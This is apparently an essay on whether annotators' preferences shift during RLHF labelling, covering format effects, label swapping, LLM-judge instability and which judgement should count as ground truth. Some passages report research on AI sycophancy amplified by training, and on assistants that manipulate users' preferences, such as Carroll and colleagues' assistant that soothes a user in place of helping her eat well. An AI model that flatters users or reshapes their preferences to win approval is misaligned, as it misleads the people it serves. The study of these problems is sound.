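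Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, had 33 annotators judge the same AI answers in two ways at different times: scoring each answer from 1 to 5, and comparing answers in pairs, with the option of no preference. If we treat the higher score as a choice and equal scores as no preference, the two formats gave the same result 60% of the time. Agreement rises to 88% if "no preference" counts as compatible with either answer. Annotators therefore reversed their choice in about 12% of cases, and the other mismatches involved a tie in one format.

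Dsouza and Kovatchev suggest that the formats may measure different things. They also found that the items on which two annotators strongly disagreed were mostly different in the two formats. But they didn't have people repeat the same format, so they can't separate the effect of the format from ordinary inconsistency. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, people repeated the same comparisons after three days. They preferred the same answer 74% of the time if they had first called it much better, and 59% if they had called it slightly better. So 60% consistency across the two formats isn't clearly worse than one would expect from asking twice in the same format. This comparison is rough, because the studies used different people, answers and ways of counting ties.

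Results differ between formats partly because the rating scale is coarse. In *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), annotators showed a consistent preference in 45.5% of pairs whose answers had equal helpfulness scores. People in the free-choice experiments also had real preferences between options they rated equally.

People also use rating scales differently. *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026) reports that, when annotators made aesthetic judgements on a five-point scale, one gave the lowest or highest score 10% of the time and another 81% of the time. The annotators' rankings agreed more closely when they compared items in pairs. Dsouza and Kovatchev found no such advantage for pairs of AI answers, so comparisons don't seem to be more reliable than ratings for every kind of material.

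### Order and layout

Annotators in *HelpSteer2-Preference* favoured the second of two answers by 5.1 percentage points. They may have been more impressed by what they read last, or the second position may have contained more answers from stronger models. Randomising positions, as Kirk and colleagues did, lets researchers tell these explanations apart. It also stops a preference for one position from consistently helping one model, although it doesn't remove the preference from individual labels.

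The order of questions can have a larger effect. *Annotation Sensitivity* (2023) describes an earlier experiment in which people judged whether tweets contained hate speech and whether they contained offensive language. They marked 46.6% of tweets as hate speech when that question came first, 39.3% when it came second, and 41.3% when both questions appeared on one screen. A person who has already marked a tweet as offensive may feel less need to also call it hate speech. None of these percentages is obviously the true rate, because every version of the task must arrange the questions in some way.

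A new interface changes several things at once, which makes its effects hard to interpret. Gooding, Werner and Cărbune (2023), in *A Pilot Study on Annotation Interfaces for Summary Comparisons*, gave six trained annotators a tool for highlighting matching words in an article and its summaries. Agreement beyond chance, measured by kappa (where 1 is perfect agreement), fell from 0.59 to 0.46. But the annotators had used the old interface for six months, and with the new one they had to rank several summaries instead of only choosing the best. Agreement recovered to 0.52 over the last 100 annotations, which suggests that unfamiliarity caused part of the drop.

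All six annotators said that highlighting was useful, although one never highlighted a word. Gooding and colleagues suggest that people may praise a tool because they want to keep their jobs. Developers therefore can't rely on asking annotators whether an interface influences them.

### Asking again in the same words

These studies are evidence that people's answers change, but none shows that the change lasts once its cause is removed, so they don't establish a change in values. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues didn't ask their trained participants the neutral question again after a break. PRISM and PluriHarms recorded inconsistent ratings, but neither included a controlled change in wording that researchers could later undo. The experiments on question order compared labels while the order was still in place.

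The wording of a question could still have a lasting effect on annotators, and Hornsby and Love's coherence model predicts one if the question keeps leading an annotator to pick the same kind of answer. An experiment could test this by randomly assigning annotators to one of two questions, "Which answer better protects the person?" or "Which answer better respects the person's wishes?", and later giving both groups new cases under the same third question. If the groups' choices still differed, the original wording would have had a lasting effect on how annotators judge answers.

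## What shifted labels do to the trained model, and how to detect them

For the trained model, the direction of a shift in annotators' preferences can matter more than its size. An invented example shows why. Suppose that each time an annotator chooses between an answer like A and an answer like B, her gap moves 0.4 points towards the one she picked. (Nobody has measured this number, and it has nothing to do with the pooled d of 0.40 from the free-choice experiments.)

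### Labels that reinforce themselves

An annotator whose gap is zero is equally likely to pick A or B the first time. Her choice then moves the gap by 0.4 toward whichever option she picks, and the Bradley–Terry formula gives her a 60% chance of picking it again. Someone with no preference should repeat an answer half the time, so a researcher who asked her twice might take the extra ten percentage points as a sign of a weak preference that existed all along, when her first answer created it.

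Now take a large group of annotators who all lean slightly towards A, with a gap of 0.2. At first, 55.0% of them pick A. Their gap rises to 0.6, and 64.6% of them will pick A next time. The rest fall to −0.2, and 45.0% of those will pick A. Across the whole group, the share is

0.550 × 0.646 + 0.450 × 0.450 ≈ 0.558

Everyone has moved by twice the size of their original gap, yet the share choosing A has risen by less than a percentage point. If a suggestion had instead moved everyone 0.4 points towards B, the majority would have switched to B.

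| What happened before the next label | Share choosing A | Gap a developer would fit |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 55.0% | 0.20 |
| Each annotator moved 0.4 towards her own choice | 55.8% | 0.23 |
| A suggestion moved everyone 0.4 towards B | 45.0% | −0.20 |

If annotators kept choosing and nothing counteracted the effect of their earlier choices, each would end up picking the same kind of answer almost every time. About 63% would settle on A and 37% on B. Self-reinforcement can therefore exaggerate a majority, from 55% to 63% here, but doesn't reverse it. It could still mislead a developer who models annotators individually, because the group would appear split into two camps with firm and opposite views, although everyone started with the same mild leaning. As with Hornsby and Love's simulation, real people would probably end up less extreme.

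### How training enlarges a shared shift

A ten-point change in the labels can produce a much larger change in the assistant. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, start from the standard description of what RLHF aims for: training multiplies the probability of each answer by an exponential of its reward, then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to one. For two answers, this means that

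new odds of A = old odds of A × exp(k × (r_A − r_B))

where k is larger the harder training pushes towards high scores. Suppose the assistant originally writes answers like A and answers like B equally often, and k is 5. If the fitted gap is 0.2, the odds of A become 2.7 to 1, so the assistant writes A 73% of the time. If the gap is −0.2, it writes A 27% of the time. The share of labels favouring A fell from 55% to 45%, but the share of the assistant's answers fell from 73% to 27%. If k is 10, the fall is from 88% to 12%.

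Random errors only shrink the gap, so training still moves the assistant towards the answer people prefer. Shapira and colleagues prove that, under weak training pressure, a behaviour becomes more common if answers that show it score higher on average than answers that don't. Only mixed pairs, in which one answer shows the behaviour and the other doesn't, can create this difference. Answers that show the behaviour can win most of these pairs narrowly and still score lower on average if they sometimes lose very badly, so counting wins isn't enough.

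They tested this on sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user's false belief. For questions in which the user hinted at a wrong answer, they generated 64 replies that agreed and 64 that corrected the mistake. Public reward models gave the agreeing replies a higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the prompts. When the researchers had a model write several replies and kept the highest-scoring one, sycophancy rose on those prompts and fell on the others. We can't tell from this where the bias came from, and annotators may have liked agreement from the start. But if the work made all annotators fonder of caution, training would amplify that preference in the same way.

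### Swapping labels on purpose

*Aligning to Illusions* directly tested how wrong labels affect a reward model. It used Anthropic's public HH-RLHF data set, which has 160,800 training pairs, and swapped "chosen" and "rejected" in a random share of them. It trained DeBERTa (86 million parameters) and Gemma-2-2B (2 billion) on this data, then tested them on 8,552 other pairs with unchanged labels.

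The reward margin is the average amount by which a model scores the chosen answer above the rejected one. Swapping 16.3% of the labels halved the margin for DeBERTa, and swapping 32.6% halved it for Gemma. Pairwise accuracy, the share of pairs in which the chosen answer scores higher, was much less sensitive to swapped labels. The figures below are for DeBERTa.

| Share of training labels swapped | 10% | 30% | 50% |
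|---|---|---|---|
| Fall in pairwise accuracy, in points | 0.9 | 4.5 | 17.4 |
| Test pairs on which the model's choice changed | 11% | 20% | 44% |

With 10% of labels swapped, the model changed its choice on 11% of test pairs, but its accuracy fell by only 0.9 points because most of the changes cancelled out. About 6% of pairs went from right to wrong, and 5% went from wrong to right. A developer who checked only accuracy would probably miss these changes.

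According to the Bradley–Terry formula, randomly swapping 25% of labels should halve a small gap, and swapping about 15% should halve a gap of 3 points. The halved margin is less serious than it sounds, because developers could make up for it by doubling k if every gap shrank by half. Increasing k wouldn't repair a gap with the wrong sign, because it would push the assistant further in the wrong direction.

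A further test used each reward model to pick the best of up to 64 answers to each of 200 prompts, then scored the picks with the model trained on unswapped labels. That model's own picks scored 0.335 points better than random answers. The picks of the model trained with half the labels swapped necessarily showed no gain, because such labels contain no information. But that model's own scores kept rising as it picked from more answers, so a developer with no clean model for comparison would have seen what looked like steady progress.

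The effect also depended on which labels were wrong. Swapping the 30% of pairs with the smallest margins nearly destroyed what both models had learned, while swapping the 30% with the largest margins left most of it intact. DeBERTa changed its choice on 40% of test pairs in the first case and 23% in the second. This would be a problem if preferences shift most on close comparisons, as both dissonance theory and the coherence model predict. *Aligning to Illusions* suggests that close pairs supply a disproportionate share of what a reward model learns. The result is still surprising, because swapping the label on two nearly equal answers should mislead the model less than presenting a much worse answer as the better one. It comes from only two small models and one data set, so it needs to be repeated before anyone relies on it.

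None of this shows how often annotators' preferences shift, because the experimenter decided how many labels to swap. Random swaps are also more like carelessness than like a shift that annotators share. And the test labels were left unchanged, which isn't possible in a real project if the same annotators provide both the training and the test labels. In the invented example, a reward model trained before the suggestion scores A above B and agrees with 55% of those annotators' labels. A reward model trained afterwards scores B above A, but its accuracy is also 55% because the annotators' preferences have shifted too.

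Test scores can even rise when labels shift. When Schroeder and colleagues scored language models against labels that people had made with those models' suggestions, F1 rose by as much as 0.56 on some individual labels.

### Whether AI judges are steadier

If people's preferences change as they work, developers might prefer to have an AI compare the answers. An AI judge usually reads each pair in a fresh conversation with the same parameters, so its earlier verdicts can't affect its later ones the way a person's might. But it can still respond to suggestions, and it may have a bias that affects every label.

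*Aligning to Illusions* tried a version of the choice-blindness trick on fifteen models. After a model had picked an answer and explained why, the experimenter calmly told it that it had preferred the other one and asked what made that answer stronger. Nine of the models went along with this at most 1.5% of the time, and the other six did so between 4% and 33% of the time. Some of them seem to have relied on the explanation they had just written. When the first reply contained only the choice, DeepSeek-R1's rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%, and three other models also became significantly easier to fool. Open disagreement worked far better. When the experimenter correctly stated the model's choice but said that the other answer was much better, the median model switched 91.4% of the time. (This figure covers thirteen models, because a coding error spoiled the test for two.)

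Those models, which include GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.3, are now old. *Jagged Judges* (2026), a study from Meta, tested nine newer ones, including GPT-5.4, Claude 4.6 Opus and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on tasks such as deciding whether a text is toxic. Verdicts changed 2–9% of the time after trivial alterations, such as a random string of characters in the instructions. They changed 25–71% of the time under scripted pushback, and 62–91% of the time when another AI argued against them. Where a correct label existed, 56–63% of the changes under scripted pushback and 70% of those caused by the AI persuader were for the worse. The researchers deliberately chose borderline items. They did not put people through the same test, so we don't know whether human annotators would change their verdicts less often. Most pipelines don't argue with their judges, so the 2–9% figure is more relevant to ordinary labelling.

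A judge that reverses its verdicts easily isn't necessarily easy to steer toward a chosen answer. Dutta and Moharir (*Stability vs. Manipulability*, 2026) challenged two GPT-4o models after they had compared pairs of answers. The models reversed 49% of their verdicts when the challenge always supported the answer they had rejected. In a second test, the researchers chose which answer to support without regard to the first verdict. The models changed 19% of their verdicts, but they picked the supported answer no more often than after a neutral request to reconsider.

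A judge's verdicts can also change when nobody challenges it, and the changes can largely cancel out in the overall score. In *Behind Aggregate Scores*, Yorke (2026) had GPT-4.1 compare two models' answers to 500 prompts twice with identical instructions. The result changed on 21.2% of the prompts, for example from a win to a tie, but the overall score moved by only about one point. When Yorke then asked for a verdict without reasoning and left out several other instructions, the result changed on a further 28.2% of the prompts, beyond what reruns would explain, and the score fell by 4.09 points.

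Judges' shared biases are more worrying for training. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, sent the same prompt twice to see how many verdicts changed anyway, then counted only the changes beyond that number. Swapping the order of the answers changed an extra 37 and 21 verdicts per hundred for two models from 2024, but at most 6 for five models from 2026. The newer models still reacted to an emotional tone and to invented citations.

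They also tested eight "typed decision models", a cheaper kind of judge that gives a probability for each option without writing text. A note claiming that most people preferred one answer, much like an AI-suggested label, biased five of these eight but none of the 2026 language models. Such irrelevant cues mostly changed the typed models' low-confidence verdicts. In all but two of the tests, the cues flipped 30% of verdicts given with less than 60% confidence and 3% of those given with more than 90%.

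Adding more judges may not help much, because the typed models and the 2026 language models tended to change their verdicts on the same prompts. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) likewise found that a majority vote among AI judges did little to improve reliability, because their errors were not independent.

A judge that gives the same verdict on the care-home answers every time may also be overlooking a difference that a person would notice. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026), judges scored 0.945 for keeping their verdict when an edit preserved a text's meaning, but only 0.319 for changing it when an edit altered the meaning.

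### When a model shapes its own annotators

A shared shift could grow if developers train the next model on the shifted labels. Suppose an assistant suggests labels and slightly favours caution. The annotators become a little more cautious, the reward model learns this from their labels, and the next assistant writes and recommends more cautious answers. Its annotators then start from suggestions that favour caution more strongly.

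Glickman and Sharot's experiment with sad and happy faces covered only part of this loop. They didn't train another network on the answers of the people the first one had influenced, so we don't know whether the bias would have kept growing.

Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, explain how it might. In their mathematical model, people tell an AI what they believe, and the AI combines their beliefs and reports the result. Each person treats the report as independent evidence, although it partly contains their own opinion, so they count that opinion twice. If the AI gives each person's belief a weight of λ₁ and each person gives the AI's report a weight of λ₂, a group of M people becomes locked into a false belief when

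M × λ₁ × λ₂ > 1

With 100 people, weights just above 0.1 are enough. The result depends on nobody realising that they are hearing their own views again.

They also looked for the loop in 837,989 real conversations between people and GPT models, collected through a public website over a year. They mainly measured how varied the moral, political and religious ideas in users' messages were. The trend in this variety turned downwards at each of three dates when the website switched to a newer version of a model. Over the whole period, though, variety fell among messages to GPT-4 and rose among messages to GPT-3.5. When the researchers followed the heaviest individual users, all six measures suggested a loss of variety after the switches, but only two of the results were statistically significant.

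Qiu and colleagues call this early evidence. They can't rule out other causes, and they want randomised trials. Even a well-established fall in variety wouldn't show that anyone's values had changed, because people may stop raising a subject once they learn that the chatbot handles it badly.

Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, study the loop for preferences instead of beliefs. In each round of their simulation, an image generator produces 10,000 pictures, simulated users select 5,000 of them, and the generator trains on the selection. The users' preferences then drift towards whatever the generator produces. When the users began by preferring aeroplanes, the share of aeroplanes rose from about 10% to over 95% in 20 rounds. When they began by preferring cats, cats came to dominate instead. When 90% of the training pictures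 in each round came from the original photographs, all ten kinds of picture stayed almost equally common.

The simulation is weaker evidence about changing preferences than it first appears. The users wanted only aeroplanes from the start, and their preferences moved only 1% of the way towards the generator's output in each round, so the generator adapted much more than the users did. The case for mixing in original data also rests more on the simulation than on the accompanying proof. Wei and colleagues prove that enough outside data leads to a single stable outcome, but at the simulation's settings, their condition for "enough" would allow only about one user-selected picture in ten billion. They acknowledge that this condition is very conservative.

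*Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (2026) found that one kind of repeated training, which didn't use preferences, rarely strengthened a trait. But it describes repeated preference training as a plausible way for traits to strengthen, since users may favour warmth or flattery, come to like what existing models do, and then supply the feedback for the next model. Nobody seems to have followed real annotators through several rounds of training to see whether this happens.

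### Why existing label logs cannot settle the matter

A log of choices can look the same whether or not annotators' preferences changed, so the very large numbers of labels that companies already hold may not be enough to detect a change.

Suppose that annotators each label two similar pairs. In one company, they all start with a gap of zero, and each choice moves the gap by 0.4, as before. In another company, nobody's preferences ever change, but half the annotators have a steady gap of about +0.95 and the other half about −0.95. In both companies, the logs will show the following:

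| First and second label | A, A | A, B | B, A | B, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of annotators | 30% | 20% | 20% | 30% |

A third label hardly helps. The share of annotators who pick A all three times is 20.7% in the first company and 19.9% in the second, and a slightly different mix of steady tastes could remove that difference. A researcher with longer records may be able to tell the two explanations apart, but only by making assumptions about how tastes vary between people. Sorting annotators by their early choices doesn't solve the problem, because it brings back the selection artifact.

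The answers that annotators compare also change. An annotator's pairs in September come from a newer assistant than her pairs in March, so she may pick cautious answers more often because those answers have improved. Developers could add the features that Ghafouri and colleagues recommend for checking consistency, such as repeated items, equivalent wordings and random order. These would separate some unstable choices from stable ones, but an annotator may also be consistent because her first choice shaped her second. A log of annotators' choices also lacks a comparison group of people who never did the work.

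Logs could still provide useful evidence if the platform assigned pairs at random. By chance, some annotators will have had more early pairs in which the cautious answer was plainly better. Researchers could compare these annotators with the others on later, closer pairs. Existing taste couldn't explain a difference, because chance decided who got more of those early pairs. But this would test only the effect of easy choices, which made no detectable difference in Alós-Ferrer and Granic's lottery experiment.

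### An experiment that could detect the change

A better test would randomly assign people to label answers either before or after rating them a second time. Everyone would first rate a set of answers about family decisions, one at a time. One group would then spend two weeks labeling these answers by comparing them in pairs under normal working conditions, and rate them all again. The other group would spend those two weeks on unrelated work, such as correcting transcripts, and rate the answers again before comparing the pairs.

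The researchers would measure how far each person's ratings had moved towards the answers she picked. Some movement would appear in both groups because of the selection artifact. Any extra movement in the group that labelled first would be an estimate of labelling's effect. The second ratings should also include new answers that nobody had compared, some cautious and some not. The researchers would check whether labels and ratings matched more closely for these answers too in the group that labelled first.

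A month later, everyone would rate old and new answers again, without guidelines or a reviewer, and fill in a questionnaire about autonomy. By then the second group would also have labelled the pairs, so the researchers would need a third group that labelled them only after this last rating. Izuma and Murayama's objection to the three-year holiday study also applies here, because the third group would label at least a month after the first group.

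A second comparison avoids this problem because it doesn't sort people by their choices. The researchers would check whether people who had labelled now rated cautious answers higher, on average, than people who hadn't. This would miss changes in opposite directions that cancelled out, but it would detect a shared shift, which is the kind that most affects a model trained on everyone's labels.

The number of people needed depends on how small a change the researchers want to detect. For an 80% chance of finding a difference of d between two groups, with the usual 5% threshold for significance, each group needs about

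n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² ≈ 15.7 / d²

| Difference to detect | People in each group | Total for three groups |
|---|---|---|
| d = 0.40, the larger pooled estimate for free choice | 98 | 294 |
| d = 0.26, the smaller pooled estimate | 232 | 696 |
| d = 0.10 | 1,568 | 4,704 |

These numbers include only participants who finish the study. If a third of participants left before the last rating, the researchers would have to recruit half as many again, or 147 per group for the largest effect. They would also need to try to test the people who left. More labels from each person would make the measurements more precise, but they can't make up for having too few people, because annotators may differ in how much they change.

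A difference of 0.10 can matter enough to justify recruiting thousands of participants. If annotators' preferences follow a bell curve and the group is evenly divided, a shared shift of that size would turn a 50–50 split into 54–46, and training could widen the gap further. An experiment with 98 people in each group would detect such a shift only about one time in nine, so finding nothing would not rule out a shift large enough to matter.

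## Which judgement should count as ground truth

Suppose an experiment of this kind finds a lasting change. Before she starts labelling in March, the annotator prefers answer B, which says the father's refusal settles the matter. In September she prefers answer A, which leaves the decision with the family, and the comparison with people who did other work suggests that labelling changed her mind. She read both answers carefully each time, so neither judgement is a careless mistake. A developer who wants one correct label for this pair needs a reason to train the assistant on one judgement rather than the other, and measuring her preferences more precisely won't provide it.

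### Preferences that people discover

The economist Charles Plott argued in *Rational Individual Behavior in Markets and Social Choice Processes* (1996) that people learn what they want through practice. Sugden explains this "discovered preference hypothesis" in *Daniel Kahneman and the concept of the true self* (2024): each person has coherent preferences from the start but may not act on them in an unfamiliar situation. Their choices come to reflect those preferences once they have enough experience and enough at stake. If Plott is right, the developer should use the September label, just as a film viewer's later picks are a better guide to their taste.

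Some evidence supports this. *Preference Discovery*, which turns Plott's idea into a formal model, cites experiments in which errors and biases decline as people repeat a choice and see the result. In some of these experiments, researchers tell each participant what an item is worth to them, and participants' choices converge on that value. The model predicts that choices will usually come to look consistent. But someone who never tries an option can't find out whether she would like it, so she may settle into consistent choices that aren't the best ones for her.

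An annotator gets plenty of practice but little of that feedback. She learns only whether a reviewer accepted her label, never whether the father fell again or the son regretted the move.

Practice can also create a preference rather than reveal an existing one. Tufano (2008), in *Are ‘True’ Preferences Revealed in Repeated Markets?*, had 200 students taste an unpleasant mixture of vinegar and Lucozade, a sweet energy drink. They then went through 30 prices from 1p to £3 and marked those at which they would drink another 60 ml. A student's bid was the highest price they refused. Students traded in separate markets of five or seven people, and each market ran six times. The middle bid became the market price, and everyone with a lower bid drank the mixture and earned that price.

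The experiment assigned students to markets at random. If the students were discovering their own tastes, average bids should have stayed about as similar across markets as they were at the start. In the first round, differences between markets accounted for 17% of the variation in bids, close to the 16% expected by chance. By the sixth round they accounted for 57%, as students had moved their bids towards the price in their own market. A student placed in a different market would probably have ended up with a different bid.

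Annotators who can see their colleagues' labels could drift in the same way. Agreement within each team would rise, and a manager might conclude that people were learning the right answer, when each team had only settled on an answer of its own.

### Preferences that people construct

Slovic (1995), in *The construction of preference*, argues that people often put a preference together when someone asks for one. He compares them to the third umpire in a story about baseball. The first umpire calls pitches as he sees them, the second calls them as they are, and the third says, "They ain't nothing till I call them." Preference learning usually treats annotators like the first umpire, assuming that they already have a preference and report it with some error.

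Slovic's evidence includes the reversals that he and Lichtenstein found between choosing gambles and pricing them. Take a 90% chance of $10 and a 10% chance of $90, which are both worth $9 on average. People tend to choose the likely win but put a higher price on the long shot. If these reversals were random slips, they would go in both directions about equally often. Since they mostly go one way, the question seems to affect which considerations people use. Naming a price, for example, may draw their attention to the size of the prize. Slovic asks in what sense preferences exist if different methods rank the same options differently.

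On this account, neither the March label nor the September label has special authority. But Braga and Starmer (2005), in *Preference Anomalies, Preference Elicitation and the Discovered Preference Hypothesis*, discuss an interpretation in which such anomalies are errors in what people state, and the underlying preferences are sound. It is hard, though, to tell which statement is the error without already knowing the preference. Sugden also reports that he and his colleagues often found that anomalies persisted after people had repeated the task with money at stake.

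A better reply is that people construct preferences from their values. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes a decision in three stages. A person evaluates the options by each of several values, weighs those values against one another where she can, and then decides. If the annotator overlooked in March that the father falls when he is alone, she left out a reason that she herself would count, and her later judgement is better because it includes that reason. If she considered the same facts both times but weighed safety against freedom differently, the three stages give no reason to prefer either judgement.

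A person might have her own view about which of her judgements should count. In emails from 2015 that Sugden published, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman suggested that people often regard one of their conflicting answers as closer to their "true self". Kahneman had informally asked people whether they would buy a theatre ticket after losing one they had already bought, and whether they would buy one after losing the same amount of money. Those asked about the lost ticket first often said they wouldn't buy another, then switched to buying when asked about the lost money. Those asked about the money first said they would buy a ticket, and gave the same answer when asked about the lost ticket. This suggests that people trusted their answer about the money more.

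The developer could then simply show the annotator both of her judgements and ask which one she stands by. But this won't always work. When people saw that they had given conflicting answers to a problem about saving lives, Kahneman found them "dumbfounded", with no sense that either answer was the real one. Sugden doubts that people think consistently about true selves at all. And if labelling changed what the annotator values, it may also have changed which judgement she endorses.

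### Consistency from an arbitrary start

People can be very consistent in judgements that began by accident, so developers who prefer judgements that stay the same might still choose arbitrary ones. In one experiment in *Coherent Arbitrariness* (2003), Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec asked people whether they would buy a product at a price made from digits of their social security number, then asked for the most they would pay. Those with higher numbers offered more. Yet people's later valuations were consistent with one another, with higher offers for better products or larger amounts. Someone who saw only those valuations would think they came from stable preferences.

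Ariely and colleagues found that experience with a product did not make the effect smaller, which counts against Plott's view. In *Tom Sawyer and the Construction of Value*, they report that people sometimes can't say whether an experience is good or bad even after trying it.

Tufano used a drink very like one that Ariely and colleagues had used, and first had the students consider a price of 5p, 25p or £1.25. This made no significant difference to their bids. Tufano suggests that the format may explain this, since the students accepted or refused listed prices, whereas Ariely and colleagues had asked people to name a figure. This is mildly reassuring for preference learning, which mostly asks people to choose. But the students still followed the market price afterwards, even with the same yes-or-no format.

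Comparisons have another advantage. Since only the gap between two answers matters, a chance event that raises all of an annotator's scores equally doesn't change her labels. They change only if chance affects how she trades one quality against another. Suppose that the cautious answer offers 2 more points of safety than its rival and 3 fewer points of freedom, and that she multiplies safety by a weight w:

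gap = 2w − 3

She picks the cautious answer 27% of the time if w is 1 (a gap of −1) and 73% of the time if w is 2 (a gap of +1). Her weight might depend on whether her first few cases were about dangerous falls or overbearing children. She could then apply the same weight to every later case and pass any test that only repeats the same question.

Consistent judgements show that an annotator has some rule, but not that she would have formed the same rule after a different first batch. A project could test this by randomly assigning new annotators to groups that start with different batches. The groups' judgements should become more alike over time if practice helps people discover what they already value. If the first batch instead has an arbitrary and lasting effect, the groups should continue to differ, even though the annotators within each group are consistent.

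### When an AI changes the person who judges it

The developer's choice is harder if the AI can benefit from changing someone's preferences. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Bob, who doesn't want to see conspiracy theories. If the AI shows them to him anyway, he becomes a believer and wants more. In the paper's model, a person's reward function depends on their beliefs, their emotions and anything else that affects how they evaluate the AI's actions. The AI can change these, and with them the reward function. There may be no plan that is best by every reward function the person could have.

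A two-step version shows the problem. Suppose an assistant has two conversations with the man whose father keeps falling. In each, it can press him to choose a care home or leave the decision to the family. At first he rates being pressed at −2 and being left to decide at 0. After the assistant presses him, he rates being pressed at +3, while his rating of being left to decide stays at 0. A conversation without pressure returns him to his original view.

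| What the assistant does | Total by his view at the start | Total by his view as each conversation begins | Total by his view at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves it, then leaves it | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Presses, then presses | −2 − 2 = −4 | −2 + 3 = 1 | 3 + 3 = 6 |
| Leaves it, then presses | 0 − 2 = −2 | 0 − 2 = −2 | 0 + 3 = 3 |
| Presses, then leaves it | −2 + 0 = −2 | −2 + 0 = −2 | −2 + 0 = −2 |

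If his starting view is the ground truth, the assistant should never press him. If his view at each moment is the ground truth, it should press him twice, because his approval of the second conversation outweighs his dislike of the first. The case for pressing him is even stronger if his final view is the ground truth, since he then also approves of the pressure he disliked at the time.

Using his starting view also causes problems, though it may seem the safest choice. If developers happen to record his preferences after someone else has pressed him, the assistant will keep pressing, and will try to win him back if he has second thoughts. Carroll and colleagues call this lock-in. They also adapt a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit, about a man whose greatest ambition is to be a poet but who would hate being one. An assistant that serves the man's original ambition would push him into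 poetry and keep him there, however miserable he became.

Carroll and colleagues compare five further objectives, which avoid some of these problems at a price:

| Objective | What the AI tries to do | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Natural shifts | Satisfy the preferences the person would have developed without the AI | Gives up on helping people improve on that development, and can still reward some influence |
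| Constrained real-time | Satisfy current preferences without altering how they develop | May leave the AI able to do almost nothing |
| Myopic | Consider only the next step | Makes the AI less capable, and influence that pays off at once, such as clickbait, remains attractive |
| Privileged | Satisfy one set of preferences that someone has identified as correct | Someone has to identify it |
| ParetoUD | Act only if every reachable set of preferences rates the result at least as highly as inaction, then choose a plan that can't be improved for one without a loss for another | Inaction is often the only plan that qualifies |

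We can't determine which objective is right from the numbers alone. The table of conversations could also describe a tutor who makes a reluctant child practise reading until the child enjoys it, and most people would approve of that pressure. Carroll and colleagues conclude that developers must either accept a very cautious AI or decide which kinds of influence are acceptable. This holds even though their model assumes that everyone's preferences, and how they change, are already known. They remain cautiously optimistic because people manage, without a theory, to help friends whose wishes change.

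They compare standard RLHF for language models to using the final view, because an annotator judges an answer after reading it. An answer that flatters her or hides its faults can raise its score by influencing her judgement. The comparison is loose, and they also class RLHF as myopic. The change between the March and September labels may have come from the act of choosing rather than from the AI. Even then, the developer has to decide whether the annotator's earlier or later view counts.

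### Agreed standards in place of preferences

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would reject that choice. They hold that an AI system should follow standards that suit its role and that the people it affects have negotiated and agreed on. They argue that developers already do something like this when they ask annotators which answer is more helpful or less harmful. The annotator is then judging how good an answer is of its kind, rather than reporting what she wants for herself, and her label is evidence about what the standard requires.

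This removes part of the conflict. Suppose that in March the annotator considered what she would want for her own father, and in September what an assistant should say to a stranger. She would have been answering two different questions, and only in September would she have been answering the developer's. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give a similar example about copyright. Most people might say they would enjoy a model that can write copyrighted stories, but that doesn't show they think developers should build one.

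A standard can also allow for choices that have no best answer. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe a good assistant as one that recognises when options are hard to compare, helps the person make an informed choice and doesn't pretend to know which is better. Answer A is better by that standard, whichever answer the annotator currently prefers.

However, people have to endorse the standard, and developers can learn what they endorse only by asking. The wording of the question and the examples beside it could influence their answers. If annotators help to write the standard after months of labelling, their changed views will go into it. People may even need to grade some answers before they know what their criteria are. Even when everyone agrees that an assistant should respect autonomy, someone must still decide whether a particular answer does so, and labelling might have altered that kind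 of judgement.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also want the assistant to let a person's values change through reflection or even drift, but without manipulating them. To follow that standard, developers need to distinguish acceptable influence from manipulation, and Carroll and colleagues found no formal rule for this. (Micah Carroll is an author of both papers.)

So the proposal makes the problem easier to manage but doesn't remove it. People can debate a written standard before anyone trains on it, which they can't do with a change in taste that an annotator hasn't noticed. The group that agrees on the standard can also include people who have never labelled anything. If months of comparing answers have made annotators prefer more cautious ones, these people won't have changed in the same way and may object to the shift.

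### Labels as useful evidence

Many developers would say that this asks too much of a label. They need labels that help them build a better assistant, even if those labels don't reveal what an annotator wanted all along. Lambert observes that RLHF began as a way to align models with human preferences, but that companies now use it largely to make models effective. If training on September labels produces an assistant that people find more useful, it may not matter how the annotators came to hold their views.

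Much of the evidence supports this defence for ordinary comparisons. When one answer invents a source or ignores half of the request, an annotator should prefer the other in both months. Boerstler and colleagues' participants hardly ever changed their answer when one patient clearly had the stronger claim to the kidney. Unstable judgements can be useful too. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that someone who picks A in 75% of contexts has a weak preference for A, and that training on it can be reasonable unless the variation comes from something irrelevant, such as the order of the answers.

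Defenders can also say that feedback may improve people's values. An annotator who has thought about two hundred families may understand better than she did in March the harm that can come from overruling a frail parent or leaving him alone. We generally trust a doctor's judgement after years of practice more than the opinions the doctor held as a student.

But a doctor sees what happens to patients, and practice can teach bad habits as well as good ones. Someone also has to judge whether the new assistant is more useful. If the annotators who supplied the labels do this, their approval may only show that the assistant has learned their new preferences. User satisfaction has a similar weakness. In another of Carroll and colleagues' examples, Alice asks an assistant to help her eat healthily, but it learns to soothe her worries about her health instead. She ends up satisfied, although her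 earlier self would have been horrified.

### Rules for different tasks

Plott's account and the defence of current practice are largely right about errors that someone can check. An annotator who has learned to spot invented sources gives better labels than she did at first, so a developer should use her later labels. The developer can confirm the improvement by looking up the sources, without asking anyone what they value.

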